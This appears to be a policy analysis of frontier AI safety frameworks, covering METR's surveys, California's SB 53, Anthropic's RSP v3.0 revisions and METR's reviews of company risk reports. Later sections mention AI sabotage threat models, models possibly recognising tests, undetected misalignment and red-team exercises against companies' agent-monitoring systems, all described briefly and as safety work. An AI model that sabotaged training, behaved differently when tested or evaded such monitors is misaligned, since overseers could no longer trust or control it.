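Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Its drafters could have read all four editions of the survey. The December 2025 edition, which sets passages of SB 53 beside the companies' policies, would be a convenient guide for someone adapting California's law. But the most distinctive part of the Illinois law, annual independent audits from 2028, goes beyond METR's definition of accountability, which requires external oversight but not an audit or a yearly interval. METR does quote two voluntary precedents, Anthropic's roughly annual review of its own compliance and G42's annual review of its framework. The closer legal precedents are the auditors in California's SB 1047 and the annual audits that the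 state's legislature cut from SB 53.

### Whether the surveys supplied the baseline

The best argument that the surveys mattered is that they supported what legislators had to believe before they would vote for SB 53. In the law's findings, the legislature declared that major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The March edition supports both statements. METR had found twelve published policies, and some lacked several of the nine elements.

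Such evidence would have been valuable after the veto of SB 1047, when supporters had to show that the new bill required little. Secure AI Project argued that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that the bill required impractical amounts of planning for hypothetical misuse. A table showing that eleven of twelve companies already had measures to protect their model weights would have been a good answer. Legislative staff may also have used the surveys as background reading without citing them.

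The origins of particular provisions support the argument that the drafters worked from other sources. SB 1047 supplied the written protocol and the figure of 10^26 operations. The California Report supplied the incident reports and the reason for requiring thresholds, which it gave through quotations from Google and OpenAI. Secure AI Project attributed the internal-use and cybersecurity requirements to the report, and others to the Stanford index. Wiener's office and Anthropic said that the bill made existing company commitments into law. The Seoul Commitments, which most of those companies had signed, contain every element that SB 53 shares with METR's list.

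This second account is better supported, because it has an identified source for most of the text, and that source is on record at several points. METR's earlier work is still relevant, since the company commitments that California codified derive partly from the 2023 proposal. The surveys may have made it easier to believe that those commitments were an industry practice. Confirming this would require a statement from a legislator, sponsor or staff member who used the surveys in this way, and no such statement is known.

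## The December 2025 edition and the policy changes of 2026

METR published the fourth edition of its survey on 9 December 2025. METR's list of updates, which runs to November 2026, includes no newer edition. The fourth edition covers the same twelve companies and nine elements as the March edition. Four companies had revised their policies in the meantime, so METR replaced their excerpts. It also added quotations from the law, so every element now has a passage from the Code beside it, and seven have one from SB 53.

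The entry on updating policies shows what the legal passages add. The companies' clauses range from Naver's promise to keep its framework up to date to Anthropic's rule that its board must approve changes. Under the Code, once a signatory has a model on the market, it must assess its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or has not been followed. The signatory must also explain each change in a change log and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The entry lets readers see, without opening either document, that Naver's clause has no comparable requirements.

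METR warned readers not to treat the comparison as a compliance check, because a gap between a policy and a law does not necessarily mean that the company is breaking the law. METR may have missed a passage, the law may not apply to the company or may not be in force yet, or the company may keep a separate document for compliance. In 2026 these separate documents became a problem for anyone comparing policies.

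### Changes in the counts

Five of the nine rows in METR's table changed between March and December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | What changed | Had the company revised its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added | No |
| Halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added | Yes |
| Halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added | No |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed | Meta no, xAI yes |
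| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added | xAI yes, NVIDIA no |

The last column relies mainly on METR's index of policies, which in December 2025 had a "last updated" field for only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The survey's excerpts support the column's entries for Cohere, which still described its framework as the first published version, and Meta, which described its own as the first iteration.

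METR therefore seems to have made four of the six additions by reading unchanged documents differently. Cohere's is easy to defend because its framework lists blocklists, classifiers and human review to intercept unsafe outputs, which METR had probably overlooked in March. Meta's is more doubtful. METR quotes Meta's plan to run initial tests on "a first checkpoint", an early saved copy of a model, and further tests if the model performs well enough. The plan covers when testing starts but includes no interval between tests and no commitment to test after release, although under METR's definition a policy should give concrete timelines. METR credited NVIDIA with two elements based on one sentence about pausing and a description of internal teams.

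xAI's changes came with a new text, so they may reflect real revisions, such as the deployment criteria that replaced the draft's provisional limits. METR also removed xAI's credit for a testing schedule. On balance, xAI went from five elements to six.

Across the twelve policies, the number of elements METR counted as present rose from 84 to 89, out of a possible 108. Four of the five additions came from METR recoding documents that the companies had not revised. On this measure, the companies had hardly moved closer together in nine months, though someone comparing the two tables would conclude that they had. METR's introduction mentions the revised policies and the legal excerpts, but not the recodings. A change log like the one the Code requires of companies would have prevented the confusion.

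The table also could not show any improvement by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because all three already had every element. The excerpts can miss changes too. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level 3 security must stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. METR's December excerpt from that version lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope but omits the footnote, which makes the protection look stronger than it is.

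### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Eleven weeks after METR's edition, Anthropic replaced the policy that METR had quoted. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. They also say that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

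Version 3.0 has four main parts:

- Recommendations for the whole industry: what Anthropic thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, including security at RAND's level 4. Anthropic will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to meet them alone.
- Commitments Anthropic makes whatever its rivals do: chiefly, to keep at least its level 3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.
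- A Frontier Safety Roadmap: a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which are not binding.
- Risk Reports: an assessment every three to six months of the overall risk from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, with its reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already had an escape clause, but it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. They say that under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 does not change the safeguards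 already in place.

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do useful safety research and leave less careful companies in the lead. It also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

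Events two weeks earlier illustrate this second reason. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the point at which a model could fully do the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold and the duty attached to it, and kept only the higher threshold of two years of AI progress in a single year. This sequence fits Anthropic's account of a bad incentive and,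 equally well, the suspicion that a company will move a threshold when its models get close to it.

### The arguments over version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. His most serious objection is that nothing in it stops a release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that its models are safe enough, but it also judges that argument, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. The old levels were useful to outsiders because Anthropic had to keep its expensive promises or admit that it hadn't. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will not maintain its ability to do so.

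He slightly overstates the absence of checks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models make its contribution to the risk small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. That is a real check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. An independent review is compulsory only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers.

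Williams and Freund were also negative at first, and they still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report justifying deployment despite a finding that the risk is too high would not have the same effect. They came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's alternatives. It could have kept the promise and either paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that admits what it will not do and publishes more about its risks to either of these.

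I find this persuasive about honesty but less so about safety, because the old promise, which Anthropic never had to carry out, still gave the company a deadline for building its level 3 safeguards. Karnofsky says those safeguards took a great deal of effort. Version 3.0 sets no such deadline for level 4. Williams and Freund would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum investment in the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop if its rivals did not.

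The Roadmap makes up for some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. The target was demanding and fairly precise, though Anthropic both set it and decided that it had met it. Other goals were less demanding, such as an early one that Anthropic completed by launching ambitious research projects.

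Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In version 3.1, issued in April, it specified that its threshold for AI research means a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. This is probably harder to reach, since progress also depends on computing power, although Anthropic says the change did not significantly alter the substance. It also stated that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit to doing so. In version 3.3, issued in May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months, too fast for a survey that appears once or twice a year to keep up.

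### Other companies, and what a new edition would count

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel, reviewing policies as of June 2026, found weaker pledges to pause at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well. But Anthropic's change cannot have caused all of this, because OpenAI had already given its leadership the final say over residual risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had adopted its open-ended list of acceptable circumstances that September. Competitive pressure on all of these companies explains the pattern at least as well.

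METR has not coded any of the 2026 texts, so the codings here are an interpretation of its definitions. On a plain reading, Anthropic's policy would no longer have either halting element, because the company no longer commits to stop when its safeguards are inadequate. The number of companies with the element for halting deployment would fall from nine to eight, and the number with the element for halting development from eight to seven. The number that firmly promise to halt development would fall from six to five, or to four if Meta has dropped its promise altogether. It is unclear from the Institute's finding whether Meta dropped the promise or only weakened it.

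The most important change to any of these policies in 2026 might not affect METR's table, because a lenient coder could leave Anthropic's row as it is. METR credited xAI with a halting condition because it had criteria for deployment, and Anthropic still requires level 3 protections for some models, though Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet that requirement. METR could also count the safeguards Anthropic would adopt if it had a clear lead, since it accepted Google DeepMind's use of "may" in March 2025.

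METR's separate list of threat models would have to change. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its policy without explaining why. It added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could manipulate how later models are trained or deployed. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer think the risks it removed are likely to be catastrophic. Thezvi points out that OpenAI and Google still treat cyberattacks as a core test. Cyberattacks would remain a common threat model, even though Anthropic, whose policy many of the other companies had used as a template, no longer lists them.

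Less would change for OpenAI at first. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it began rewriting Version 2 only that summer. Google DeepMind's codings are based on version 3.0, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced on a page that now includes an update from April 2026. The panel found in June that nobody clearly had the authority to act on xAI's thresholds, which casts doubt on the company's coding for halting, already a generous one. Microsoft and Amazon have the most secure codings for halting, because both explicitly promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They would lose the element only if they withdrew that promise.

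### Legal wording and separate compliance documents

By late 2025, the law had begun to shape the policies that had helped inspire it. The best evidence is in the December edition, where METR prints version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework beside the Code. The Code requires a signatory to reassess its framework early if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". Google DeepMind uses both phrases for the same purpose and divides its annual review into the same two parts, adequacy and adherence. It also uses the AI Act's terms "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring". Version 3.0 came out about ten weeks after the final Code, which Google had signed.

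Drafters and companies had discussed the Code in workshops, so some of the shared wording could have started with Google. But the Act's vocabulary dates from 2024, so Google can only have taken it from the Act. Version 3.0 also added harmful manipulation, the Code's name for one of its four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind now has a heading for each of the four if its section on misalignment counts as loss of control, although it describes its misalignment levels as illustrative. No comparably distinctive wording connects METR's survey with the Code.

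Other companies responded with a second document on legal compliance. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

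Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties and SB 53's starts at just over 50, so a document written for California has to cover much smaller disasters.

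Separate documents also make it less clear which promises the state can enforce. If a company puts the minimum in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, the state may be able to enforce only the minimum. But a court might decide that the voluntary policy counts too, particularly if the company presents the two together, as OpenAI does by writing that both describe its practices. Thezvi asks whether Anthropic moved its goals into the Roadmap to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but he offers no evidence that it did.

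The law may also have influenced the Risk Reports. Williams and Freund find the Risk Reports' contents broadly consistent with the summaries that SB 53 requires every three months and with the reports that the Code requires. The interval of three to six months would suit both, but this is weak evidence of influence because Anthropic was already testing on a six-month cycle before either text was final.

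These changes complicate any further edition of the survey. If METR read only the voluntary policies, it could record a company as lacking an element that the company has accepted in its compliance framework. Reading the compliance frameworks as well would mix commitments a state can enforce with ones a company can drop at any time, and METR's table has no way to show the difference.

### METR's reviews of what companies do

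A company can also fall short of a commitment in its policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and in one field it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. It judged that these lapses had done minimal harm to safety at most. METR's first edition had correctly listed elicitation among Anthropic's commitments, but readers learned about the shortfall only because the company disclosed it.

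METR had started to examine what companies do in practice before its last survey came out. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. In March 2026 it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In October and November it published reviews of two sections of the August report.

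These documents are much easier to test than a policy. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the two that METR reviewed, is a chain of numbered claims. These include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not detected is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it does know about. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that its models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, or that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. A reviewer can dispute one claim and work out which conclusions depend on it, which isn't possible with a promise to assess risks.

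Some METR staff have also worked inside the companies. In March 2026, METR reported that one of them had spent three weeks attacking part of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its agents and found several new weaknesses. Both companies have all nine elements in the survey, but comparing their policies would not have revealed these weaknesses.

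But the reviews cover far fewer companies than the survey. Those METR published in 2026 concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access, while the survey includes companies such as Naver and G42 that few outsiders examine. METR also helped shape Anthropic's first policy, so it isn't a complete outsider at the company it has reviewed most often. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, so much of this work may depend on the company continuing to want it.

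Anthropic says that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. This argument is weaker now than it was in February. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to fund risk assessments and evaluations of companies' monitoring systems.
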